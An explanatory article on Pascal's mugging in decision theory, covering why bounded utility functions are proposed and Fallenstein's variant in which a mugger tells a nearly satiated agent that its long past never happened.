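# Pascal's mugging against bounded utility functions

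## Pascal's mugging and the reply from bounded utility

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. A stranger with no credentials asks for a small sum of money and promises an enormous reward, or threatens enormous harm. Hardly anyone thinks the agent should pay, but the prevailing theory of rational choice seems to require it, because a large enough reward makes up for any probability above zero, however small. One popular reply is to put a ceiling on how good any outcome can be. This stops the original mugging, but it is less clear whether it stops every version. A variant from December 2012 is directed against agents who have adopted the ceiling and lived almost long enough to reach it.

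### Expected utility

A utility function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) defines it, gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Under the theory, the agent should take the option with the highest total. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives a simple example in which the agent values only money. Someone offers the agent a bet on a fair coin that wins $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails. Heads contributes half of 6, or 3, and tails contributes half of −4, or −2. The bet is therefore worth 1 and declining is worth 0, so the agent bets.

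One argument for obeying this rule is that over many bets, the average winnings almost certainly come close to the expected value. The philosopher Petra Kosonen (2022) objects in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that this argument fails in the cases at issue here. If the prize is so improbable that it will almost certainly never arrive, however often the agent plays, then refusing will almost certainly turn out best. The other argument rests on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and meets two further conditions called continuity and independence, then its choices match those of someone who maximises the expected value of some utility function. On this reading, the utilities describe which gambles the agent would accept, and they need not measure pleasure or any other feeling.

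### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Knuth's notation for very large numbers, in which each added arrow repeats the previous operation. So 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the number of victims, is a tower of exponents (3 to the 3 to the 3 and so on) with about 7.6 trillion layers.

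The agent in Yudkowsky's post starts from a simplicity prior, such as Solomonoff's, under which a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Magic powers from outside the world take a long program to describe, so the threat starts with a tiny probability. But the number of victims adds almost nothing to the program's length, because a very short program defines 3↑↑↑↑3. No computer in our universe could finish running that program, but the prior depends only on length. Adding another arrow lengthens the program by a few bits and raises the stakes by a factor too large to write without arrows. Yudkowsky's example of a small fraction is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

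Readers objected under the post that the stranger might just as well kill everyone if he *does* get the money. A similar objection works against Blaise Pascal's original wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should believe in God for the sake of an infinite reward. For every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it, and because infinite stakes all count as the same size, it is easy to argue that they cancel. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. If the deaths are more probable after a refusal than after a payment, even by one part in a number with enough digits to fill a Bible, the difference outweighs everything else the agent could do with five dollars. There is some reason to expect a difference because, as one commenter put it, people keep their word more often than chance would dictate.

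In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with a promise and added specific numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his promise at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers two thousand times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal sensibly still declines, because he doubts that the man has that much money, and his credence in the promise falls as the promised sum rises.

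The mugger then offers happiness instead. He claims magic powers that can produce any finite amount of it, and he gets Pascal to state his credence that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise to use them. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. He values his wallet at one happy day, or 1 util, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected gain of 100 utils against a loss of 1. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

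Pascal concedes that his utility function is unbounded, with 2,000 happy days worth twice as much as 1,000. He also agrees to assign the same credence to every promise, whatever its size, and a reader might well think that this second concession is his mistake. Let R be the promised reward, p(R) the agent's credence in a promise of that size, and c the utility of the money. The agent should pay when p(R) × R is greater than c. If p(R) shrinks more slowly than R grows, a mugger who has been turned down can succeed by raising his offer enough. The agent is safe if p(R) falls at least in proportion to R, as *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* recommends. Under the simplicity prior, p(R) does not fall that fast, so Yudkowsky's version of the problem does not need Pascal's second concession.

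One could try to adjust the probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so a claim that someone has this power should lose probability in proportion to the number. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that we would then have to start out almost certain that nobody alive today can do anything about global warming, since any remedy would affect billions or trillions of people yet to be born. The reply from bounded utility leaves the probabilities unchanged and limits R instead.

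### What a ceiling does

A bounded utility function has values that never rise above a finite ceiling or fall below a finite floor. The function can keep increasing towards the ceiling without reaching it. In that case, more happy years are always better, but later years add less and less utility, and their total contribution is finite.

The protection follows in two lines. Let c be the utility that the agent gives up with five dollars, and let D be the most that any offer could add to what it would have if it refused. An offer that succeeds with probability p is then worth at most p × D, and the agent pays only if

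p × D > c, that is, if p > c/D.

The break-even credence, c/D, is the probability of success at which paying and refusing have equal expected utility when the mugger makes the best offer the scale allows. Below it, no offer can make paying worthwhile. (If the five dollars no longer matter once the reward arrives, the exact figure is c/(c + D), which is practically the same when c is small.) Adding more arrows to the promised number barely changes its probability under the simplicity prior, and now barely changes the utility of the reward either.

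Suppose utility runs from 0 to 100, the agent's utility would be 50 if it refused, and five dollars are worth a millionth of a util to it. The break-even credence is then one in fifty million. At the credence Bostrom's Pascal gave, one in 10 quadrillion, the best conceivable offer is worth 50 divided by 10 quadrillion utils, which is 200 million times less than the five dollars. The same calculation applies to threats, with D as the distance down to the floor. The definition needs a floor as well as a ceiling because Yudkowsky's mugger, unlike Bostrom's, makes a threat instead of promising a reward.

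A ceiling on utility protects the agent only if c/D is larger than its credence in the mugger, and a very high ceiling makes c/D very small. Kosonen accordingly counts agents with a high enough upper bound among those who pay. In Bostrom's dialogue, where c is 1 util and the credence is one in 10 quadrillion, Pascal keeps his wallet only if D is no more than 10 quadrillion utils. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* uses a payment of 20 and a limit of 20 billion, which give a break-even credence of one in a billion. It also asks who should choose the limit, and on what grounds. If the limit is too high, the agent is open to mugging again, and if it is too low, the agent runs out of things worth doing while plenty of good can still be achieved.

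### Other reasons for a ceiling

Unbounded utility has problems besides Pascal's mugging, and some of them don't involve a stranger who claims magic powers. If the mugging were the only problem, a bound might look like a patch for one odd case.

*The Lifespan Dilemma* presents a chain of trades that Yudkowsky built from an argument by Wei Dai. You have an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, you may swap this for a 79.99992% chance of living 10^(10^(10^10)) years. The probability falls by only one part in a million and the lifespan grows enormously, so the swap looks worthwhile. You are then offered more swaps on similar terms. After about two billion of them, you have a one in 10^1000 chance of a lifespan that takes a tower of 2,302,360,800 tens to write down, and you will almost certainly die within the hour.

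Diminishing returns alone do not stop the chain of swaps. Even if utility grows only with the logarithm of lifespan, the first swap raises utility from 10 billion to 10^(10 billion). A ceiling on utility does stop the chain. If early death has utility 0 and the ceiling is 100, a swap that lowers the probability of the prize by one part in a million is worth making only if it raises the prize's utility by more than about one part in a million. No swap can do that once the prize's utility reaches 99.9999.

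Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a similar story about a devil and 50,000 trades, and conclude that every theory of risky prospects has at least one of three defects. It may be reckless, and give up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. It may be timid, and sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods. Bounded utility therefore has a drawback even without a mugger, since an agent at a utility of 99.9999 will not accept a one-in-a-million cut in its chances for any lengthening of life.

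A second problem comes from gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. In a version of the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2 utils if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite. This conflicts with the Continuity axiom, which requires that some mixture of a better and a worse gamble be exactly as good as one in between. Any mixture that includes a chance of playing this game is infinitely good, so none can be exactly as good as a modest certain prize. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms imply a bounded utility function. This is true if the axioms cover gambles like this one, but an unbounded function can satisfy them if they cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes.

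Probably the most damaging result for unbounded utility is Peter de Blanc's proof, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), that under Solomonoff-style probabilities a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. His *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends this result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes. The agent assigns each computable environment a nonzero probability with a computable lower bound, and its utility depends on what it perceives.

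De Blanc's proof works much like Pascal's mugging but involves no mugger. He defines B(n) as the largest output that any of the first n programs produces, and shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. He then constructs environments that yield at least B(n) utils. Their probabilities cannot shrink faster than some computable function, so for infinitely many n, the environment's utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1. The sum for expected utility has infinitely many such terms, so it does not converge.

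This is worse for the agent than losing five dollars. If utility has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, and if it has no lower bound either, it is undefined. The agent then can't use expected utility to choose between paying the mugger and refusing him, or between any other actions. De Blanc lists several solutions, including an uncomputable utility function and a smaller set of hypotheses, and suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest. A bounded function works because expected utility is an average of possible utilities, and an average of numbers that all lie between two limits must lie between them too.

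### What the break-even credence depends on

If the agent's utility function covers its whole life, the values of c and D in the calculation above can change over time. D is the distance between the ceiling and where the agent would stand if it refused, so an agent that has already had a great deal of good has less left to gain. If the agent that stood at 50 has since climbed to 99, D has fallen from 50 utils to 1. Had c stayed at a millionth of a util, the break-even credence would have risen from one in fifty million to one in a million, and the agent would be harder to mug. But c also shrinks, because whatever five dollars can buy adds less to a life that is already close to the ceiling. Whether c or D shrinks faster depends on the shape of the function.

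Both quantities therefore depend on how much good the agent has had so far, which it has to infer from its memories and other evidence about its past.

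## The mugger who says the long life never happened

In December 2012, Benya Fallenstein described a way to mug an agent that seems hard to mug because it already has nearly all the good its utility function allows. The mugger tells the agent that most of its life never happened, so that it has plenty left to gain. The scenario is a follow-up to Yudkowsky's original post and to *The Lifespan Dilemma*.

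### The scenario

Fallenstein starts with an ordinary mugging. A stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use powers from outside the simulated world to grant 4↑↑↑↑4 years of fun. The simplest way to stop him, Fallenstein suggests, is a bounded utility function, and the post gives an example with a ceiling of 100 utils:

| Life | Utility | Room left below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Any future in which advanced AI turns out well | at least 50 | at most 50 |
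| A billion years of fun | 80 | 20 |
| A googol years (1 followed by 100 zeros) | 99 | 1 |
| A googolplex years (1 followed by a googol zeros) | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| 4↑↑↑↑4 years | 100 minus epsilon | epsilon |

Mathematicians use epsilon to mean a positive quantity as small as one likes. On this scale the ordinary mugger fails, because even 4↑↑↑↑4 years are worth only 20 utils more than a billion years.

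Suppose the universe turns out to have room for TREE(100) years of fun, a finite number far larger than 4↑↑↑↑4, and the agent has already lived through 4↑↑↑↑4 of them. A mugger tells the agent that it is really only a billion years old and lives in a very convincing simulation. He offers to use his powers from outside the simulation to extend its life to a googol years in exchange for five dollars.

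The mugger is lying, as Fallenstein says. But if he were telling the truth, the agent would be at 80 utils and could get to 99. That 19-util difference is more than an agent that has spent ages within epsilon of the ceiling has had at stake in a very long time. Fallenstein concludes that anyone who truly has this utility function must agree that they would want to pay.

The mugger offers a googol years of life, a negligible fraction of the life the agent remembers. If the agent's memories are accurate, another googol years would add less than epsilon to its utility, so the offer is valuable only if the mugger is also right that the long life never happened.

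Fallenstein explains in a note that 4↑↑↑↑4 stands for any lifespan long enough to bring the agent's utility within epsilon of 100, and with some bounded functions that lifespan would have to be far longer.

### The premises

The argument behind this false-record mugging, to give it a short name, has five premises:

1. The agent's utility depends on the good in its whole life, including the part that is already past.
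2. Its utility function has a ceiling.
3. According to its record, meaning its memories and other evidence about its past, the agent has had so much good that it stands just below the ceiling.
4. The agent gives some probability above zero to the false-record hypothesis, on which the record is a fabrication and the agent has had far less good than it believes.
5. If the record is false, paying makes the promised gain more likely.

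So an agent close enough to its utility ceiling gets a higher expected utility from paying than from refusing, provided that the probabilities in premises 4 and 5 are not too small relative to the room left below that ceiling. Specifying how large those probabilities must be takes most of the effort.

The first premise relies on a utility function that ranks whole lives. If the record is true, every life the agent can still have includes the same 4↑↑↑↑4 years of fun, so all of these lives have a utility between 100 minus epsilon and 100. One reader of the scenario objected that a utility function ranks outcomes and that utility doesn't accumulate over the years, so a very old agent should still have plenty of ways to get about 100 utils and should turn the mugger down as a younger one would. The agent can still get about 100 utils, but if the record is true, it will get them whether or not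 it pays, so the five dollars count for very little.

Premise 4 requires utility to depend on something the agent can be wrong about. De Blanc's theorem concerns utility functions that depend only on what the agent perceives. If an agent had such a function and a perfect record of its perceptions, a mugger would gain nothing by disputing its past, because the agent could work out from that record how much utility its past had contributed. The agent in Fallenstein's scenario cares about years it has really lived, and false memories of those years would feel just like true ones. How probable it should consider false memories is a separate question.

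As for premise 5, another reader proposed testing the mugger with a loan. The agent accepts his offer and asks to borrow the five dollars from him at 20% interest, with repayments spread over its enormous new lifespan. A mugger who could deliver that lifespan would have no reason to refuse, since he would get back far more than he lent, so a refusal counts against him. He can still answer that the beings he represents will accept only five dollars now. That sounds like an excuse and should lower the agent's credence in his offer, but not to zero. Exposing this mugger wouldn't settle the matter, because the agent could think of a similarly far-fetched use for its money without his help.

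### When the agent pays

Let p be the probability that the record is false and that paying brings a googol years which refusing would not have brought. Let c be the utility that the agent gives up with five dollars if its record is true. The expected gain from paying is p × 19. The expected cost is almost exactly c, because the agent is almost certain that its record is true. So it pays if

p × 19 > c.

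In an ordinary mugging, c could be anything, depending on what the agent would have done with the money. Here c has an upper limit. If the agent keeps the five dollars, its utility can't rise above 100. If it hands them over, it has still lived the life in its record, which by itself is worth 100 − r, where r is the room left. The difference between keeping the money and handing it over is therefore at most r:

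c ≤ r.

The agent therefore pays whenever p × 19 is greater than r, even if the five dollars would have bought every good thing it could still get.

Invented figures show how large the effect is. The first agent really is a billion years old and knows it. Five dollars are worth 10^-9 utils to this agent, and no offer can add more than 20, so its break-even credence is 10^-9 / 20 = 5 × 10^-11, or one in twenty billion. A stranger makes the best possible offer, and the agent's credence that he will deliver is 10^-20. The offer's expected value is therefore 2 × 10^-19 utils, one five-billionth of what the five dollars are worth, so the agent refuses.

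Now take an agent whose record leaves it 10^-30 utils of room, and suppose that five dollars would buy all of that room. With 19 utils at stake, the break-even credence is 10^-30 divided by 19, or about 5 × 10^-32. If p is again 10^-20, the mugger's offer is worth 1.9 × 10^-19 utils, which is 190 billion times the cost. The agent pays, although its credence is the same as before and the prize is slightly smaller, because the five dollars are now worth at least 10^21 times less to it.

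At a credence of 10^-20, the argument shows that the agent will pay once the room left drops below 1.9 × 10^-19 utils. The agent would probably start paying well before that, because five dollars buy only a small part of what it can still get, so c is likely to be much smaller than r.

The condition p × 19 > c leaves out one possible loss. If the record is false, the five dollars belong to a billion-year-old, to whom they are worth 10^-9 utils, and the mugger may take them and do nothing. So, assuming the record is false, the offer must be one a billion-year-old would accept. With these figures, that requires a credence in the mugger of about one in nineteen billion.

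The agent's decision therefore depends on how it arrives at 10^-20. Suppose it gives a probability of 10^-18 to its record being false, and a one in a hundred chance, in that case, that the mugger can and will deliver. The product is 10^-20. The extra expected loss from paying is about 10^-18 × 10^-9, or 10^-27 utils, which is tiny compared with the expected gain of 1.9 × 10^-19, so the agent pays. But suppose it is nearly sure that its record is false, and the 10^-20 comes entirely from its doubt about the mugger's powers. Then it reasons like the billion-year-old in the first example and refuses.

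The mugging therefore works only on an agent that would find the mugger fairly credible if his story about the record were true. This isn't so strange, because if the record is false, the mugger has told the agent a surprising truth that people inside the simulation would have struggled to discover. That is some reason to think he is in contact with the outside. He could also be a liar who guessed right, but the required probability is only one in nineteen billion.

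### Why raising the offer is unnecessary

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's muggers win by naming a bigger number, but the false-record mugger gains almost nothing that way. If he offered a googolplex years instead of a googol, the stake would rise from 19 utils to 19.9. If he told the agent that it has had no good at all, the stake would rise only to 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, about five times as much. By contrast, in the example above, the agent's own good fortune had already reduced the value of five dollars by a factor of at least 10^21 before the mugger arrived.

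In an ordinary mugging, the value of five dollars and the most that an offer can add both shrink as the agent nears its utility ceiling. When the mugger offers the false-record hypothesis, the cost c is still the cost to an agent with an immense past, so it has shrunk. But the possible gain is now the gain to a billion-year-old, which is as large as it ever was at that age.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar choice that involves neither a mugger nor a tiny probability. You choose between two gambles on a fair coin. In gamble A, heads brings 10^10 extra years of happy life and tails brings one hour of misery. In gamble B, heads brings 10^80 extra years and tails brings two hours of misery. Suppose that 10^10 years take you extremely close to the upper limit of how good extra years can be. The further years in B then add almost no value, but the second hour of misery still counts in full.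 This makes A the better gamble, which Beckstead and Thomas find deeply implausible.

A person who picks A in effect ignores heads and chooses according to what happens on tails. The long-lived agent does the same when it pays the mugger. If its record is true, hardly anything it does can matter, so it acts as if the record were false. Heads and tails are equally likely, whereas the agent thinks its record is almost certainly true. But for any fixed probability that the record is false, that possibility still decides the choice if the stakes are small enough by comparison when the record is true.

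This brings back the kind of behaviour that a ceiling on utility should have prevented. A bounded utility function lets an agent refuse the swaps in the Lifespan Dilemma and keep its probable long life. Late in that life, though, the same function leads the agent to give up something it almost certainly has for something it almost certainly won't get. Beckstead and Thomas say that timid theories in general, including those with bounded value, also recommend certain long-shot bets, and that this undermines their supposed advantage over reckless theories.

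The bounded agent is still better off than the unbounded agents in de Blanc's proof because it can compare its options, even though the comparison favours the mugger.

### A credence that falls as the record grows

The argument shows that an agent with any fixed credence p above zero will eventually pay, if it can get close enough to its ceiling. But at any given moment the agent has some room left, so it would refuse the mugger if its credence were low enough. Suppose it has 10^-30 utils of room and the five dollars are worth all of it. With a credence of 10^-40, the agent can keep its money. If its credence stays at 10^-40 while its life keeps improving toward the ceiling, it will eventually pay.

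An agent that has lived longer may have more evidence that its life was real, so its credence p may fall as the room left gets smaller. If p falls fast enough, p × 19 never exceeds r, and the guarantee never takes effect.

Suppose an agent that has had n units of good has a utility of 100 − 100/n, for n of at least 1, so that its utility is bounded above by 100. Five units are then worth 80 utils and a hundred are worth 99, so a mugger who says the agent has had only five, and offers to bring it up to a hundred, is again offering 19 utils. An agent with n units is 100/n utils below the bound. If five dollars buy one more unit, they are worth about 100/n² utils to an agent that has already had many.

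If the agent's confidence in the mugger, p, stays at 10^-20, the guarantee takes effect once n passes about 5 × 10^20. If p falls as 1/n², the expected gain is 19/n², which is less than the value of five dollars at every n, so the agent never pays, however long it lives.

However, the agent can still be mugged when p falls faster than the room left. Suppose p falls as 1/n^1.5, which is faster than 100/n falls. At a million units of good, the room left is 10^-4 utils, p is 10^-9, and the mugger's offer is worth 1.9 × 10^-8 utils. The offer is worth far less than the room left, so the guarantee does not apply. But the agent still pays, because five dollars are now worth only about 10^-10 utils. To be safe, the agent needs a credence that falls at least as fast as the value of whatever the mugger asks for, and that value can fall much faster than the room left.

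### Lives that can still go wrong

The step from c to r also assumed that after paying, the agent would have at least the utility its past had already secured. This is true on Fallenstein's scale, which counts years of fun, because later events can't reduce the number an agent has already had. Most people would want a utility function to count suffering too. If future suffering can cancel past good, an agent just below its ceiling can gain almost no utility but may lose a great deal.

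Suppose that suffering lowers the agent's utility by an amount that doesn't depend on what it has enjoyed before. For five dollars, the agent can buy a safety device that reduces the chance of a painful accident, which would cost it 1 util, by one in a billion. The five dollars are then worth 10^-9 utils, whether the agent has lived a billion years or 4↑↑↑↑4 years. As long as such devices are for sale, its break-even credence never falls below about 5 × 10^-11, so at any age it refuses the offer to which it assigns a credence of 10^-20.

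The argument depends heavily on how suffering enters the utility function. One could instead subtract the bad years from the good ones first and apply the bounded function to the total. A thousand years of agony would barely change a total of 4↑↑↑↑4 years of fun, so the agent's utility would barely change either. An agent with such a long past would be nearly indifferent to ordinary accidents as well as ordinary pleasures, and only suffering on the scale of that past could lower its utility much. If there is a chance that keeping the five dollars would prevent a catastrophe of that size, c can be larger than r. The agent then has to weigh one absurdly improbable story against another, and the five premises don't guarantee that the mugger's story will outweigh the other.

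Counting suffering separately gives the agent a firmer reason to refuse, but it makes the agent very cautious about longer life. Once happy years have contributed within 10^-30 utils of their maximum, more of them can add at most 10^-30 utils. The agent would then turn down any extension of its life, however long and happy, that came with one more hour of misery, if that hour lowered its utility by more than 10^-30 utils.

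## What it means to be near the ceiling

Fallenstein's agent has a utility just short of 100 because of all the good years behind it. One reader objected that this misunderstood what utility is, because utility doesn't accumulate. Years later on LessWrong, the forum where the post had appeared, someone asked how an agent with a bounded utility function should choose if it is unsure how close it is to the bound. The person who replied raised a similar doubt. They did not see what being close to the bound could mean, since a utility function only summarises an agent's preferences.

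### Why utility does not accumulate

The reader who commented on Fallenstein's post cited *Pinpointing Utility*, an essay that allows only two operations on utilities: averaging them by probability and comparing the results. An agent can't experience or store utility. Utilities also belong to whole outcomes, so a day spent as a whale, the essay's running example, need not add the same amount to one life as to another. The LessWrong wiki's entry *utility function* adds that utility can't have diminishing returns, because it is the unit in which we measure diminishing returns on everything else.

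Fallenstein's utility function ranks whole lives, and it stays the same as the agent ages. But the agent has fewer possible lives left as time passes, and after 4↑↑↑↑4 years all of them have a utility within epsilon of 100.

The wiki entry gives a similar example about money. Most people would take a certain $1,000,000 over an even chance of $2,000,010 or nothing. If having nothing is worth 0, $1,000,000 is worth 1 and $2,000,010 is worth 1.2, then the gamble is worth 0.6 and the certain million is worth 1. The second million adds only 0.2 units of utility, though each unit still counts as much as before. Likewise, an agent is near its ceiling when it has had so many years that any number of further years would add very little utility.

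Near the ceiling, each further happy life or happy day provides less utility. A commenter under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in defence of bounded utility, first wrote that each further unit of utility becomes less valuable, but corrected this after the author objected that utility is itself the unit of value. Fallenstein's scenario requires only the corrected claim. Even *Pinpointing Utility* is compatible with it. The essay suggests that a tasty sandwich might add the same amount to a sunny day as to a rainy one, but only under certain conditions, including that the person's happiness is not "near saturation".

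### Knowing the function but not the total

The person who asked the later question wanted the world to contain many happy people, no matter where or when they lived or who had helped them, with each additional person counting for a little less. Someone with these preferences can write down the whole utility function and still not know how much another million happy people would add, because that depends on how many there have already been. (The objection that bounded utility makes present choices depend on ancient history is a separate one.) An agent that cares about its own happy years would have the same problem if amnesia made it forget how many it had already had.

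Someone could have the wiki's utilities for money but forget whether they already have a million dollars in the bank. They would know that a first million is worth 1 and a second is worth 0.2, but not whether a new million would be their first or second. They could find out from a bank statement, but not by thinking more about the value of money.

The person who replied to the question suggested describing such cases as uncertainty about outcomes, with the utility function known. That fits the scenario well because the outcome is a whole life, including the part already lived. An agent that doesn't know its past therefore doesn't know which outcome it will get, even if it can predict its future perfectly.

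### Doubts about values

An agent can also be unsure how high its ceiling is. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* bases its ceiling on introspection, which doesn't give an exact number. When the writer imagines better and better worlds, each improvement seems to add less, as if the worlds were approaching an optimum. A commenter there asked how anyone could determine the bounds, and complained that a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like a failure to care about large numbers, while one so high that it takes up-arrow notation to write down might as well not exist.

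An ordinary mugger could try to exploit this doubt. If the agent gives some probability to a much higher ceiling, he can raise his offer until it counts for a lot on the higher scale. The usual answer is to average the candidate functions, weighted by their probabilities, and use the average as the agent's utility function. If the agent is 99% sure that its ceiling is 100 and gives the remaining 1% to a ceiling of a million, the average has a ceiling of 10,099, which is still finite. But if the candidates have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and ceilings of 4, 16, 64 and so on, they add 2, 4, 8 and so on to the average, so it has no ceiling and the agent never had a bounded utility function. Averaging also requires a common unit for all the candidates, and the axioms of expected utility don't provide one.

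Finally, an agent can be unsure which utility function is its own, and some candidates may approach the same ceiling much more slowly than others. This doubt makes the false-record mugging harder to pull off. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, whose record leaves it 10^-30 utils of room and whose break-even credence is about 5 × 10^-32, gives 1% credence to a second function. On that function, happy years lose their value so slowly that five dollars are still worth 10^-9 utils to the agent. The weighted average value of five dollars across the two functions is then at least 10^-11 utils, and the break-even credence rises to about 5 × 10^-13. At a credence of 10^-20, the agent would have paid without the second function but now refuses.

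The false-record mugger therefore needs the agent to doubt how much good it has already had, and doubts about its values don't help him.

### Changing the units

If everything the old agent can still gain is worth 10^-30 utils, perhaps switching to a smaller unit would make five dollars matter again.

Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change any choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. You like Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both describe the same preferences.

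Changing the unit of utility doesn't help the agent. Multiplying every utility by 10^30 raises the utility the agent can still gain from 10^-30 utils to 1, but it also raises the difference between a billion years and a googol years from 19 utils to 1.9 × 10^31. The break-even credence is a ratio of two differences, so it stays at 5 × 10^-32. An agent is near the ceiling when everything it can still gain is small compared with what it could gain if its past had been short.

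One could instead build a new scale for each decision. *Pinpointing Utility* recommends giving 0 to the worst result possible in that decision and 1 to the best, and points out that a choice among horrors in hell then has the same form as a choice of lunch. An agent that is certain of its record can give 0 to the life it has already had and 1 to the best life it can still reach, and small pleasures then matter to it as much as they ever did. But once it gives any probability to the false-record hypothesis, the scale must also cover lives of a billion years and a googol years, and the lives that the agent can have if its record is true again occupy only a tiny stretch at the top.

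### When the past drops out

In the later LessWrong discussion, the person replying also argued that however close an agent is to a bound, it can go on choosing as it did before, because its remaining prospects may be a scaled-down copy of its earlier ones. This is a claim about the shape of the function, and it is true of one shape, the exponential. Let n be the number of good years in a life, and let

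u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/s).

The ceiling is 1, and s determines how quickly the function approaches it: every s years, the room left shrinks by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Suppose the agent has already had b good years and will have x more. Then

u(b + x) = 1 − e^(−b/s) × e^(−x/s) = u(b) + e^(−b/s) × u(x).

The first term, u(b), is the same whatever the agent does. The second term is the utility that x years would have for an agent just starting out, multiplied by a positive number that depends only on the past. A known past therefore adds a constant to the utility of every option and shrinks the differences between options by the same factor, which amounts to a change of units.

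For example, let s be 100 years. The agent can choose 50 more years for certain, or a gamble with an even chance of 200 more years or immediate death. If it has no past years, the certain option is worth 0.39 and the gamble 0.43, so it gambles. After 10,000 good years, both values shrink by the same factor, about 10^43, so it still gambles.

Ordinary muggings don't get any easier to resist as the agent ages. Suppose the agent will die tonight unless it finds a way to live longer, and five dollars will buy it one more day. For an agent with no past, that day is worth 0.000027 and the best possible offer is worth 1, so the break-even credence for paying the mugger is about one in 36,500, and it is the same at every age.

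For comparison, if five dollars buys one more unit of good under the earlier function 100 − 100/n, that unit is worth 100/(n(n + 1)). The most an offer can add is 100/n, so the break-even credence is 1/(n + 1). That is one in six after five units and about one in a million after a million units. An agent with this function therefore becomes easier to mug as it gets older, even by a stranger who doesn't question its past.

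Economists know the exponential function well for this property, which they call constant absolute risk aversion: a person's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change with wealth. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is useful in studies of insurance, where researchers often can't observe how rich a household is. It also describes a second property, which is that if someone with these preferences prefers gamble X to gamble Y, adding an unrelated risk to both doesn't reverse the preference. If an agent maximises expected utility, either property implies that its utility function is exponential or, as a limiting case, a straight line, which has no ceiling. So with any bounded function that isn't exponential, a known past will change some choices.

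The second property covers an agent that doesn't know its past. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to have had 100 good years or 10,000. The multiplier e^(−b/s) is 0.37 in the first case and about 4 × 10^-44 in the second, so the average is about 0.18. If each option would have the same results in both cases, this average multiplies the value of every option, and the agent makes the same choice it would make if it knew its past.

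### Doubt that is linked to the offer

The calculation with an average multiplier works only if the agent can learn nothing from the past about how its options will turn out. Most research on background risk, meaning risks that a person bears whatever they choose, makes a similar assumption. Tsetlin and Winkler (2005), in *Risky Choices and Correlated Background Risk*, drop it for a decision-maker considering a risky project while other projects are under way. They find that the best decision can be very different from the one that seems best when the correlation is ignored. Courbage, Peter and Rey (2022), in *Incentive and welfare effects of correlated returns*, note that dependent risks have long been recognised as important, especially in insurance.

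The false-record mugger creates a dependence of this kind. Suppose the exponential agent has a record of 10,000 good years, and the mugger tells it that it has really had only 100. The multiplier is e^-100 if the record is true and e^-1 if the mugger is right, so an extra year counts e^99 (about 10^43) times as much if he is right. If his offer can succeed only when he is right, the multiplier is no longer a common factor that can be taken out.

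Let q be the agent's credence that its past was short, and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities that the mugger will deliver if the past was short and if it was long. Let k be the value of the day that the agent gives up, which is one in 36,500 of the best possible offer. If the mugger makes that offer, the agent should pay when

q × e^-1 × (p₁ − k) + (1 − q) × e^-100 × (p₂ − k) > 0.

If p₁ and p₂ both equal p, the condition becomes p > k for any value of q. The agent will then refuse unless it thinks the mugger has a better than one in 36,500 chance of delivering, however much he makes it doubt its past.

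Now suppose that the offer can't succeed if the record is true, so p₂ is 0, and that q is 10^-20. The short past is very improbable, but its multiplier is 10^43 times as large as the long past's, so it outweighs the long past by about 10^23 to one in the agent's calculation. The agent therefore chooses as if it were certain that its past was short. If it thinks the mugger has a one in a hundred chance of delivering in that case, it pays, although its overall credence that paying will work is only 10^-22. If the mugger had no link to the agent's past, the same overall credence would be below the break-even credence by a factor of about 3 × 10^17.

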